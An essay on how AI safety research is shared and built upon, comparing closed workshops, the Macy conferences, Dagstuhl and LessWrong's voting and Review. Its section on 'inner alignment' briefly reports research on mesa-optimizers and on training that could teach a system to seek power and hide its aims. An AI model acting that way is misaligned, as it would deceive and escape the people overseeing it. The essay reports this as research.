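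MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a case study based on conversations with many of the contributors, traces the idea to posts on LessWrong in December 2011 and February 2012. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in Madison, Wisconsin, built on those posts but got little reaction from the other researchers. In July 2012 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area for another workshop, met several of them in person and left encouraged. A month later Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer who had written the first of the posts, told him during a visit that his construction had a fatal flaw. LaVictoire fixed the flaw, then found that the construction also didn't meet his own definition of an optimal program.

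At the April workshop he taught the others his construction, and they reworked it into a simpler class of programs. Two Google engineers, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote software that could work out how any two of these programs would play against each other. Near the end Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, designed the program that became the centrepiece of the paper. LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June. At another workshop in September, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found one of the minor proofs harder than expected, and LaVictoire eventually cut the result. In December Benja Fallenstein found a gap in the main argument and supplied patches. The paper went online as a preprint in January 2014, nine months after the April workshop. MIRI later announced that a workshop at AAAI-14, a mainstream AI conference, had accepted a shorter version.

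LaVictoire found his starting point on the forum and published a draft there within two months, but the encouragement, the central construction and at least one serious objection came from face-to-face meetings. A reader who saw only the forum's record would think the work was more solitary than it was.

MIRI's list of workshops is less accurate about the April meeting than its case study is. It gives the meeting the same title, number and eight participants as the one in July. It omits LaVictoire, Barasz and Christiano, who all worked on the result in April and are among the paper's six authors. Somebody probably copied the wrong entry. MIRI (2013) had announced the April meeting as the second workshop, and LaVictoire also called it the second when he presented the draft on LessWrong. Because the case study appeared within a year of the events, a reader today can correct the mistake in minutes.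 Husbands and Holland, by contrast, needed several archives and interviews with men in their eighties in Britain and the United States.

### Larger meetings and their public talks

The best-known closed meeting in AI safety was larger and had a different purpose. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then less than a year old, gathered researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *2015 a year in review* puts attendance at about 80. The organising committee included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the meeting.

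The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference kept journalists out and invoked "Chatham House Rules". The usual Chatham House Rule lets people report what was said without identifying the participants. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) instead explains the rule as a promise that nobody would share a participant's talk or statements without permission. The institute then published the programme, a group photograph with names and a list of participants with biographies.

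Speakers could release their talks, and thirteen of the seventeen allowed the institute to post their slides. The four with no slides on the page include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk. There is less of a public record of the panels. On the Sunday, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the novelist Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on a panel about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, is science or fiction. Outsiders can find out who was on the panel but not whether anyone changed their mind.

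The meeting had prompt public results. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, an account from a Cambridge research centre, reports that the participants produced a set of research priorities. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI had over 70 signatures by 11 January, including those of all three DeepMind founders. The letter shows what prominent people were willing to sign within a week of going home. In its review of the year, the institute wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. If the conference persuaded some of them, we can't tell from the record which arguments did so.

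Today the nearest thing to a regular series is the Alignment Workshops run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in its fifth year. They have been held in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. The London workshop was held on 2 and 3 March 2026, and FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports more than 200 participants. The programme committee included Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer who writes as kyungeunlim recalls that the bar for admission was higher than expected, even after a fellowship in the field.

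Nearly 200 people met in Seoul on 6 July 2026 for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. Conversation was off the record by default, according to the event page, but the organisers let in registered journalists and promised to post full sessions online. On 28 July FAR.AI published a summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which identified the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards as a common theme. The *Alignment Workshop* series page also has programmes and recordings from earlier meetings. For a policy conference in 2025, FAR.AI promised recordings only of the on-the-record sessions. It also runs smaller specialised meetings, such as a May 2026 workshop in San Francisco on verifying AI development.

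An outsider can learn far more from the workshop recordings than from Puerto Rico's slides. But a speaker from an AI company has reason to be careful in front of a camera and a few journalists, so the frank exchanges presumably happen in the corridors. The workshops also have about two hundred people, roughly eight times as many as Fremont-Smith allowed. That is too many to interrupt one another usefully, and the recordings capture the kind of talks he had wanted to get away from.

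### Gordon and Dagstuhl

Other sciences have run closed meetings for decades and have reached opposite conclusions about what to release. The Gordon Research Conferences, which cover many fields, formally announced a ban on recording or citing their sessions in 1937. Their *Policies* treat everything participants present, including posters and remarks in discussion, as private communication. Quoting it requires the contributor's written consent, and nobody may photograph slides or post about the material on social media. The organisers also ask authors to leave references to the conferences out of their papers.

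This last request goes further than the Ratio Club ever did. Historians can at least learn from Barlow's recollections where his ideas came from, but a scientist who follows the Gordon policy deliberately hides the connection. The organisers still want the science made public, and they strongly encourage participants to publish under their own names. They say the privacy makes people willing to show early results and untested theories.

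Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, also restricts attendance at its seminars, which last three days or a week. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminars* explains that the directorate checks a list of intended participants before anyone is invited. But since 2011 each seminar has normally produced a public report with an executive summary, abstracts of the talks and accounts of any working groups. Under the procedure in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Reports*, the organisers appoint a "collector", typically a junior researcher, who takes notes on panel discussions and sessions about open problems. The collector then asks the speakers for abstracts, usually with a strict deadline about two months after the seminar. The centre's funding rules require documentation, and the report is also meant to serve researchers who could not attend.

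Under the Dagstuhl method, speakers write their own abstracts and nobody publishes a transcript, so an embarrassing question may go unmentioned. This protects candour fairly well, but an outsider can still find out within months who spoke, what they claimed and which problems the group thought were open. MIRI's 25 workshops were about the size of a Dagstuhl working group, and someone could have collected abstracts from the participants on the April 2013 list with little trouble.

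### When secrecy does harm

Critics argue that closed meetings hide mistakes from people who could catch them, leave newcomers guessing and lead outsiders to repeat work. Defenders can reply that this matters little if the results soon appear in journals, where everyone can read and criticize them. The Gordon conferences rely on this argument, and the Ratio Club's history supports it. The club's members had laboratories, careers that depended on publishing and journals in which to place their papers, so the public missed mostly their conversations.

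The reply is weaker for AI safety, because people often had less reason to write results up and fewer places to send them. MIRI's list of workshops, which runs to 2018, gives a rough measure. Results from three of the five workshops in 2013 are listed as "still being written up", though some of that work may have come out in other forms. All six workshops in 2015 led to public posts about projects participants had begun. For the thirteen workshops from 2016 to 2018, the list gives topics at most, and no results. The forum could do the journals' job quickly when people used it, as LaVictoire did, but they were not obliged to.

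In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, explained that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Soares worried that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help others build more powerful AI. It might take years to see where an insight led, and researchers who worried about this held back from having ideas at all. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room.

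Soares could not defend withholding results by saying that they would soon reach journals, because he thought publication itself might do the damage. He acknowledged that withholding them would make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers. Outside colleagues would get less help and give less feedback, and donors would find it difficult to tell whether the work deserved support. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of most of these problems. He also accepted that long delays would give others less time to build on a finding and make it more likely that somebody would waste effort rediscovering it.

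His claim that early results were of little use to outsiders is less convincing. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism that most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. But Soares also wrote that Maxwell did this by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept it private by default, only someone who shared his laboratory could have done the same.

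The evidence that secrecy makes people more candid is also weaker than its defenders suggest. MIRI relied on its researchers' impressions, and the Gordon organisers on their long experience. Members of the Macy group argued fiercely even though a stenographer was in the room, because they could cut their remarks before publication. The five Macy meetings without proceedings were reputedly the liveliest, which may count in favour of secrecy, but they were also the first five, so novelty may explain it.

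Even prompt publication loses some of what a good meeting establishes, because papers report what worked and leave out what didn't. LaVictoire's first construction failed, and a minor theorem needed a proof too long to be worth printing. Anyone working on the same problem would want to know both. MIRI's case study preserved them because somebody asked the participants while they still remembered. At Dagstuhl, a junior researcher with a two-month deadline can do the same after every seminar.

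## Building on earlier work

Knowledge accumulates only if newcomers can find earlier work, see what it settled and start from there. A record of failed attempts saves no work if the next person to try the problem doesn't find it. A newcomer might also find forty discussions of a problem without learning how the argument ended, or misread a familiar result because its main term has since changed meaning.

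People who can't find earlier work tend to rediscover it under a new name. If nobody records which questions are settled, new participants repeat the old arguments. If definitions shift, two researchers can agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. One case proves little, since scientists sometimes have good reason to reopen a question, but a field where these problems keep recurring is probably losing much of what it learns.

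### McCulloch's points of agreement

In 1953 McCulloch wrote the Macy group's own account of what it had settled, which the editors printed as an appendix to the last volume of the Transactions. He recalled that the meetings began because Wiener and his friends had shown how widely the idea of feedback applied, from steam engines to human societies. The group spent its early sessions clarifying the idea and working out how to use it in very different fields. Members also made observations and ran experiments between meetings, though collecting the data usually took years.

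McCulloch also reported that the group had come to see information as the crucial variable in a feedback loop. The signal that returns to the controller matters for the information it carries about the result of the action so far, not for its energy. For example, the current in a thermostat's wire is tiny compared with the heat of the furnace it controls. This conclusion led the group to computing machines, codes and language.

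The summary also covers the capacity of memory, which members had come to treat as something they could estimate, though they agreed more on how to pose the question than on the answer. They had tried at least two methods. Von Neumann started from the number of neurons and connections, in the calculation that Pitts showed to be invalid. Von Foerster, in his first talk to the group at the same 1949 meeting, started from the rate at which people forget.

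McCulloch wrote that "our consensus has never been unanimous", and that even if it had been, he saw no reason why God should have agreed. He also thought that the members considered themselves grossly ignorant.

The summary came too late to help newcomers prepare for a Macy conference, because the volume containing it appeared in 1955, two years after the last meeting. The Transactions also have a cumulative index, which helps readers follow a subject such as memory from one volume to another, but it doesn't show which of the participants' views survived.

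### Were the ideas already there in 1942?

In a 2003 essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, Randall Whitaker argues that the ten conferences added little. He says the 1942 meeting had already set out feedback, circular causality (chains of causes that loop back on themselves) and a way to explain purpose by present mechanisms, and had made social scientists enthusiastic about these ideas. He grants only two later additions, the name "cybernetics" and some allusions to information theory.

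Whitaker also doubts that the members were trying to build a shared theory. If they had been, the publication of Wiener's 1948 book should have been the high point of the series, and it was not. Nobody left calling himself a cybernetician. The members mostly wanted to know how the ideas applied to their own research.

McCulloch's summary supports Whitaker on feedback, since McCulloch wrote that Wiener and his friends had worked out the idea before the meetings began. The two disagree about how much the addition of information theory mattered. Whitaker mentions it as an exception, while McCulloch considered it the discovery that turned the group towards new subjects. However, the group adopted the theory from Wiener and Claude Shannon, who developed it elsewhere, and Shannon came to only three meetings.

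Adopting an idea still counts as building on earlier work. In his 1950 talk on speech over a noisy channel, Licklider took the language of information for granted before an audience that included psychologists and anthropologists. Whitaker counts new themes, so a group that spends seven years learning to apply and correct its ideas will seem to have made no progress. Pitts's correction of von Neumann added no theme, but it kept later members from relying on a bad calculation.

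The group did neglect electrical engineers' earlier work on feedback. Whitaker notes that this work went back about two decades, yet no guest or presentation seems to have dealt with its connection to cybernetics.

### Reinvention after the conferences

Cybernetics later suffered the same neglect. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, argues that other researchers keep reinventing its key ideas. His example is the Santa Fe Institute's research on complex systems, which deals with the order that arises when many simple parts interact. He finds that the institute's writers rarely refer to cybernetics or systems theory, although cyberneticians held several conferences on self-organising systems in the early 1960s.

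Umpleby gives no citation counts, and he is an interested party. He took his doctorate at Illinois, where von Foerster ran the leading American centre for cybernetics, and he later led the American Society for Cybernetics. His example also concerns ideas that cyberneticians developed mostly after the Macy series ended, so it is better evidence about what happened to the field than about how well the conferences worked.

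His explanation does go back to the conferences, though. He thinks cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals, and that the movement may never have come together. (He also blames universities, where cybernetics programmes closed when their founders retired.) Mead said much the same in 1968. She and others had hoped for a language abstract enough to cross disciplines and precise enough for hard human problems, but "the whole thing fragmented".

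By Umpleby's account, the fragments of cybernetics did well separately. Von Neumann's and Turing's ideas went into computer science and artificial intelligence, Wiener's into electrical engineering, and Mead and Bateson's into anthropology and family therapy. McCulloch's interest in the brain and the mind led to what von Foerster in 1974 called second-order cybernetics. Engineers who improved control systems were building on earlier cybernetics whether or not they used the word. But researchers lost the connections between the fields, so someone in one field could spend years on a problem that someone in another had already solved.

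The definitions also multiplied. Von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems. Umpleby lists five versions of this distinction from four people, including two of his own. In the late 1980s the American Society for Cybernetics decided to concentrate almost entirely on the second-order kind, and its membership fell to about one hundred.

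### Finding earlier work on the forums

In the late 1970s the cyberneticians had something like a web forum, discussing systems theory by email and computer conferencing for three years. A National Science Foundation grant paid the telephone charges, and when it ran out, their universities would not take over the cost. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have had much longer to develop ways of directing readers to older work.

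The hyperlink is the simplest way to connect a forum post to earlier work. References in a printed book lead only to earlier work, but a forum post also shows the later posts and comments that link to it, which LessWrong calls pingbacks. A reader who finds a claim from 2020 can see whether people were still discussing it in 2024.

Users also tag posts, and each tag has a page with a short wiki article and a list of posts. For example, the EA Forum page *AI Alignment Forum* describes the Alignment Forum's history and purpose above a list of relevant posts. Sequences put posts in reading order, as Yudkowsky's did for his essays. Newsletters pick out recent work for people who can't read everything, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* was still doing this for research papers on the Alignment Forum in 2026.

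These tools find and arrange posts, but readers still have to work out what the posts show as a whole. Distillation is meant to help by turning scattered or difficult work into one clear account. In April 2022 organisers announced a contest for students to write such accounts of AI safety research.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series, gives newcomers an overview of the whole field. The reviewers went through every Alignment Forum post of the past year, along with papers and other sources. They gathered more than 2,000 links, kept about 700 and arranged them by research agenda. They spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they are not specialists in most of what they cover. They want to help new researchers see their options and the standing criticisms of each. McCulloch, by contrast, wanted to state what a group now agreed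 on. An agenda's place in the review does not show how much of it others accept.

According to *Voting results for the 2022 review*, LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022. Pingbacks, which are links from other posts, could show which of these others had built on, but for years the site had no way to sort posts by them. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023) ranked the posts using a database query. The top post of 2022, with 158 pingbacks, was "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

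Such counts need careful interpretation because authors link to their own posts. One commenter on *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* joked that their own posts would probably all drop off the list if self-citations were excluded. Another replied that a popular follow-up is a good sign for the original post even if the same person wrote both. A link also doesn't show whether the later writer used the earlier post, attacked it or mentioned it in passing. In *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, a user wanted a list of these articles to learn the site's language, but was told that only the 2023 count existed.

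### Two literatures

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) was the first large attempt to map what the field had written. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with books, blogs, interviews, wiki entries and newsletter summaries. For comparison, they added about 28,000 LessWrong posts and papers on other subjects. The whole collection came to more than 53 million words.

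Kirchner and colleagues concentrated on the Alignment Forum and arXiv. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content received similar lists. A second program reduced these lists to a map, and a standard clustering method divided the texts into five groups. The researchers looked at who wrote in each group and which words came up most before naming the groups.

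Theoretical work on the foundations of alignment, human values and governance tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on training agents and on tools such as language models tended to appear on arXiv. There was no sharp boundary between the two sources on the map. Work on foundations was the oldest, and a few people wrote a disproportionate share of it. The most prolific, Stuart Armstrong, had 154 articles in that group alone.

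The map shows which texts resemble each other, which is only weak evidence that one builds on another. If two people independently have the same idea, their texts will appear close together, while a paper that tests a forum idea experimentally may appear far from the original post. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that the number of groups was partly a subjective choice and that similar articles need not share a method. To find out whether applied researchers were building on the forum's theory, someone would have to trace the citations.

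The project also showed how quickly a hand-made list goes out of date. At first, the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to collapse after 2019, while the forum kept growing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent papers because they had extended a list from 2020 by hand. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers, used it to search arXiv's AI section, and found that the number of papers had grown as fast as the forum.

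More recent collections do not cover both literatures well. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database built by a former quantitative trader with about a month's experience in the field. The trader started from about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the AI model Claude read those that seemed to be about safety. The database grew to nearly 4,000 papers, but the trader warned that this method under-represents blog posts and other work without an arXiv version. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, leaves out the forums and acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis would include them. A newcomer who starts from either collection will see much less of the theoretical work that Kirchner and colleagues found on the forum.

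### How "inner alignment" changed its meaning

The history of the term "inner alignment" shows what researchers kept and what they argued about again. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization". They called the objective that training rewards an AI system for meeting the base objective. The trained system may itself search for ways to reach a goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the base objective. The inner alignment problem is to prevent that mismatch, while the outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

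Suppose developers train a system to leave mazes, and every training maze has a green square beside the exit. The system may learn to look for green squares, which works until it enters a maze without one and can't find the exit. Most people would call this a failure of inner alignment, but others soon used the term in conflicting ways and would disagree about whether it applies here.

| Researcher | When inner alignment fails | Does it fail in the maze? |
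|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | A mesa-optimizer has a goal that does not fit the base objective | Yes, if the system is a mesa-optimizer |
| Rohin Shah | In new circumstances a system behaves as if it had another objective, whatever its internal workings | Yes |
| John Wentworth | Training stops before it has fitted the mesa-optimizer's goal to the training environment | No, because more training on the same mazes would not have exposed the flaw |

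In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020), Hubinger tried to end the confusion with a diagram in which solving the smaller problems solves the larger ones. A system is fully aligned if it does nothing that people would judge bad. It must have acceptable aims and what Hubinger called capability robustness, meaning that it pursues those aims competently in unfamiliar situations. Its aims will be acceptable if the base objective is good and the system has objective robustness, meaning that its behaviour stays true to that objective. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness and applies only to mesa-optimizers. Hubinger rejected the broader use of "inner alignment" that Shah preferred.

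The Alignment Newsletter linked to the post two days later, so the definitions spread quickly, but readers did not agree on them. In the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, one reader could not see how objective robustness differed from inner alignment. Another preferred not to separate objective robustness from capability robustness, because they expected more computing power and data to improve performance smoothly, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. A later reviewer asked what it means for a system to perform "well" in unfamiliar situations, since no system can do well in all of them, and wanted a simple mathematical model.

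Nearly fifty later posts and comments link to Hubinger's definitions, the latest from 2025. Some built on them. One post from June 2021 reported observed failures of objective robustness, so people could now look for Hubinger's distinction in real systems. Others reopened the question of definitions, with titles such as "Re-Define Intent Alignment?" and "Inner alignment: what are we pointing at?"

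Alex Turner went further and rejected the division itself. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) explains that many researchers hoped to write down what people want as a training objective and then get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argued that each step of this plan contains a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Anyone who accepts his argument will stop looking for separate solutions to the two problems.

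Even so, the confusion continued. A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* points out that the terms can reasonably describe either ways AI might go wrong or problems that a particular plan has to solve. For example, someone who wants to contain a misaligned AI takes the danger of inner misalignment seriously but doesn't have to solve inner alignment.

Hubinger's usage had also changed by November 2025. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal document for the AI company Anthropic, describes inner alignment as the problem of making sure models do not generalise in misaligned ways. Hubinger offered this only as a gloss, but it is close to the broad meaning Hubinger had ruled out five years earlier. A student who looks up the term now has to check who was writing and when.

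Later work has built on the claims behind the term better than on its definition. In a presentation in early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources of inner misalignment, and the 2025 post revisited all three. The first was that training a model to predict text might give it dangerous goals of its own. Hubinger lowered the estimate for this from 5 to 10 percent to between 1 and 5 percent, because much larger models had shown no sign of it. The second was that further training might bring out misaligned personalities. Researchers had since seen this happen, though only in forms they could easily detect.

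The third and largest worry, at 20 to 25 percent, came from the 2019 paper. Training a system to pursue goals in the world over long periods might teach it to seek power and hide its aims. Hubinger thought developers had not yet done enough of this kind of training to test the idea. Six years after the paper, the argument was still under discussion, with a stated probability and an account of what evidence would bear on it, which makes it easier to check than anything in the Macy record.

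### Repetition and loose exploration

Some repetition on the forums is wasted effort. The former trader who built the 2026 database had found no clear way to search for relevant papers. Commenters asked whether Claude's search had found the Alignment Research Dataset, an existing collection of forum posts and papers that grew out of Kirchner and colleagues' work. Its maintainer replied that the public copy was out of date and offered the code behind it, which the trader began using to add forum posts. Forum users did not prevent the duplication, but they put the trader in touch with the maintainer soon after the database went online.

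The yearly review also has a section called "Graveyard" for research agendas known to be inactive, and the reviewers try to keep track of ideas that did not work out. Journals rarely give failures this much room. Such a list is most useful when it explains why each project ended, since the idea may have been wrong or the only researcher may have taken another job.

Errors in such a review can spread to everyone who relies on it. A commenter connected with AE Studio, a company whose work appears in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, reported that the review listed three of the company's outputs with correct links but invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that did not seem to exist, with what looked like a placeholder link. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. The reviewers said that they had written the review entirely themselves and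 had described how they used such models.

Kirchner and colleagues note that some researchers consider alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term based on Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature, meaning that the field has not yet settled on one dominant approach. They argue that the exploratory character of the research may be a strength, because it helps keep the field from becoming rigid. The Macy conferences give this view some support, since a group that had fixed its definitions in 1946 might have had less room for information theory two years later.

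Researchers can explore freely and still read what others have tried. In a small experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents worked on reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents achieved 23.3 percent of the possible improvement when they could read one another's findings on a shared forum, but only 17.1 percent when they could not. In another comparison, removing their review of earlier literature cut the result from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

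Each condition was run only once, and the two full versions differed by about as much as the forum seemed to contribute. The agents also had a score to improve, which people working on the foundations of alignment usually don't have. Still, the agents that could not read earlier work did worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance of that work helped exploration.

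## Deciding which claims to trust

Researchers who build on earlier work also inherit its mistakes. They cannot check everything they use, so they need other signs of which claims are sound. At the Macy conferences, experts challenged a speaker on the spot, which mainly helped the people in the room. Forum voters and journal referees also help readers who took no part in the discussion and may know little about the subject.

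### Objections at the table

This kind of criticism worked well at the sixth conference, in 1949, when Pitts corrected von Neumann's argument about the brain's neurons. Von Neumann had put the argument in numbers, so someone with the right training could test each step and find the mistake. The argument failed despite von Neumann's reputation and even though the physiologists liked its conclusion.

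But Pitts had refuted only the calculation. The conclusion could still have been true, since the chemistry inside neurons might matter however many neurons there are. Pitts also had a stake in the outcome, since the message had called his work with McCulloch into question. A journal's referee could have reported that the argument failed and the question remained open, and the editor could have asked von Neumann to try again. The Macy editors printed the discussion without such a verdict. A psychologist who opened the volume to learn whether the brain has enough neurons would have had to judge the mathematics without help.

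This method also depends on who attends. At the first meeting, Wiener and von Neumann said their theories would be useful in economics and political science. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' chronology, no economist or political scientist came to any of the ten conferences, so nobody from either field was there to object.

The group also lost some of its potential critics. It invited Köhler, who was never a member, after failing to agree on definitions of "field" and "Gestalt" at its second meeting. Before he arrived, Bateson and Northrop wrote to McCulloch to question the attention the group was giving him. When Köhler spoke in October 1947, he described perception in terms of continuous fields, while McCulloch and Pitts thought the brain handled separate, coded signals. McCulloch and Pitts dismissed his theory as lacking any empirical basis. They may have been right about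 the evidence, but their treatment of him upset Harrower, who later left the group.

The geneticist Delbrück attended only one meeting. Its first day was entirely about language, which may partly explain why he disliked the meeting so much. By the time he gave Heims his scathing opinion of it, the group could no longer answer his criticism or learn from it.

Some critics stayed and met steady resistance. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie kept presenting psychoanalytic ideas, and Pitts and others kept attacking them. At the sixth conference, where Pitts corrected von Neumann, Kubie raised the problem of the observer, arguing that therapists had to stay as detached as possible from their patients. Wiener pointed out that scientific measurements can also disturb what they measure. By the society's account, this was the only time the group discussed the problem explicitly, although it became central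 to second-order cybernetics two decades later. The society blames the hard scientists' hostility to talk of subjective experience, but it has a stake in second-order cybernetics and may exaggerate the loss. Even so, the group was good at finding faults in a calculation and had no comparable way to judge an idea that nobody had yet stated precisely.

### Karma and agreement

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down. They can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one, and a strong vote counts for more if the voter has earned a lot of karma. A score of 100 may therefore come from many newcomers or from far fewer established users. This weighting makes it harder for newcomers to change which kinds of posts and comments score well, but it also gives people with popular views more influence over which views become popular next.

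Comments receive agreement votes separately from karma, and these can be hard to interpret. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), one user's page of short notes, includes a 2026 comment about the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster had said that, according to OpenAI researchers, one of the company's models had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The comment had 145 points of karma and 23 of agreement. Readers clearly thought the news was worth seeing, but those who voted "agree" may have meant that the proof was probably right, that Buckmaster had reported the conversation accurately, or that he had reason to be upset with OpenAI.

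The Alignment Forum scores posts separately from LessWrong. For example, *Kaj's shortform feed* (Sotala, 2018) has 6 points on LessWrong and 2 on the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum's selectiveness is also a mild form of certification, though a post can appear there without anyone having checked its argument. LessWrong's moderators also curate posts, giving a few they consider especially worthwhile a prominent place on the site.

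Karma is a poor guide to whether a post's reasoning is sound, because people vote for many other reasons. The list of 2024's highest-scoring posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, begins with a fundraising appeal for LessWrong and Lighthaven (612 points), an album of songs (590) and a collection of OpenAI emails (548). Readers presumably valued all three, but a referee would have found little in them to assess.

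### The LessWrong Review

LessWrong tries to correct such first impressions with its annual Review. It compares the Review to peer review, but posts are between one and two years old when users review them, so the excitement has faded and flaws have had time to surface. *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), a post by a member of the LessWrong team announcing the Review of posts from 2024, explained that the site needs this because most of the questions its users discuss don't allow quick, decisive experiments. Even when researchers can run experiments on AI models, it is often unclear how much the results bear on whether AI will kill everyone.

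Users nominate posts for two weeks by casting preliminary votes. A post with at least two positive votes goes on to a month of discussion, in which anyone can review it. It needs at least one review to reach the final vote, which lasts two weeks. Voters have to at least skim a post's reviews before settling their vote on it. The moderators treat the result as a strong guide to which posts to honour, but reserve some right to make their own judgments.

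Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10 and a vote of strength 9 uses 45. These figures fit the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the vote's strength, so each extra unit of strength uses one point more than the last. A voter can give fifty posts a 4 but only eleven posts a 9, which encourages people to save strong votes for the posts they care about most. If someone uses more than 500 points, the software scales all their votes down. For the final ranking, the team also weights each person's votes by the power of their strong vote, so established users again count for more.

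One commenter thought the budget of voting points was too large. The commenter argued that only very active users would have read enough posts to spend it, which would give them extra influence, and expected to raise some votes just to use up the points. The results can also depend on who votes. In the Review of posts from 2020, voters as a whole gave first place to a project on estimating the risk of catching covid, while users with at least 1,000 karma preferred a draft report on when to expect advanced AI.

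*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* show how few posts get this attention.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed at least once, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Chosen for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

Only about 4 percent of the posts from 2024 received a review and a positive vote total. The number of posts fell by almost a quarter from the year before, but the number of nominations hardly changed, so the limit seems to be how much volunteers are willing to reread. Of the 363 people who voted on the 2024 posts, 135 cast at least six votes.

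Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay "On green" went through the whole Review process. In it, Carlsmith describes an attitude to the world that he calls green, distinct from both passion and the pursuit of knowledge, and argues that a wise future should preserve it. GreaterWrong lists the essay with 337 points, 47 comments and 3 reviews. It needed two positive votes and one review to reach the final vote. The organiser who reported the results singled out John Wentworth's review of it as particularly interesting. LessWrong now displays a summary of the essay with others from the Review. Carlsmith wrote six of the Review's top fifty posts, including the winner.

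A newcomer can see from this that many users still valued the essay after a year or more, and can read what three people wrote about it. The votes do not show that Carlsmith is right about what a wise future should preserve. A journal's referees could not have settled that either, but they might have pointed out the weak steps in the argument before anyone else read it.

### Criticism within the Review

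In January 2026 the organisers extended the discussion period because they thought the leading posts needed more thorough and critical attention. *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* explains that, ideally, authors would fix the notable errors that reviewers found, but people disagree about what counts as an error, and an author may not accept that there is one. The site therefore displays a line from a critical review next to the post's summary if the review has at least 10 karma. This shows casual readers that somebody objected, whereas readers of the Macy volumes have to read the speeches to find out.

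The rules can also discourage criticism. A post without reviews can't reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review may help a post they consider bad. One commenter on the announcement suggested that critical reviews should not count towards this requirement. Another complained that the Review is used to find good posts when it should be used to find popular posts that were wrong, and proposed an "anti-review" to do this. A third replied that anyone could get such a list by comparing the highest-karma posts with the Review's results. However, a popular post may do badly because it is out of date or nobody got round to reviewing it, so the list would still need checking.

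Reviews may not change many votes. The organiser who reported the 2024 results said that few reviews had influenced their own voting. One that did was by Zack Davis, the reviewer with whom LessWrong's voters disagreed most that year. Davis was still allowed to write despite this disagreement, and the organiser publicly thanked him. Köhler had no similar standing at the Macy conferences after his one appearance.

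The Review does not measure how often popular posts turn out to be right. To find out, someone would have to collect old claims whose truth is now known and compare the scores of the posts that made them, including unpopular posts that nobody nominated. In January 2021 a user polled readers on how likely they thought 26 claims from the posts under review were to be true. Researchers can later use such answers to test whether readers' confidence was justified. LessWrong has also experimented with letting users bet on which posts will do well in the Review, but those bets predict voters' opinions, which may be wrong.

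### Thorstad's case for referees

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in June 2023 that all this is no substitute for anonymous expert review before publication. He was criticizing research by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of this research concerns AI and appears on blogs and forums.

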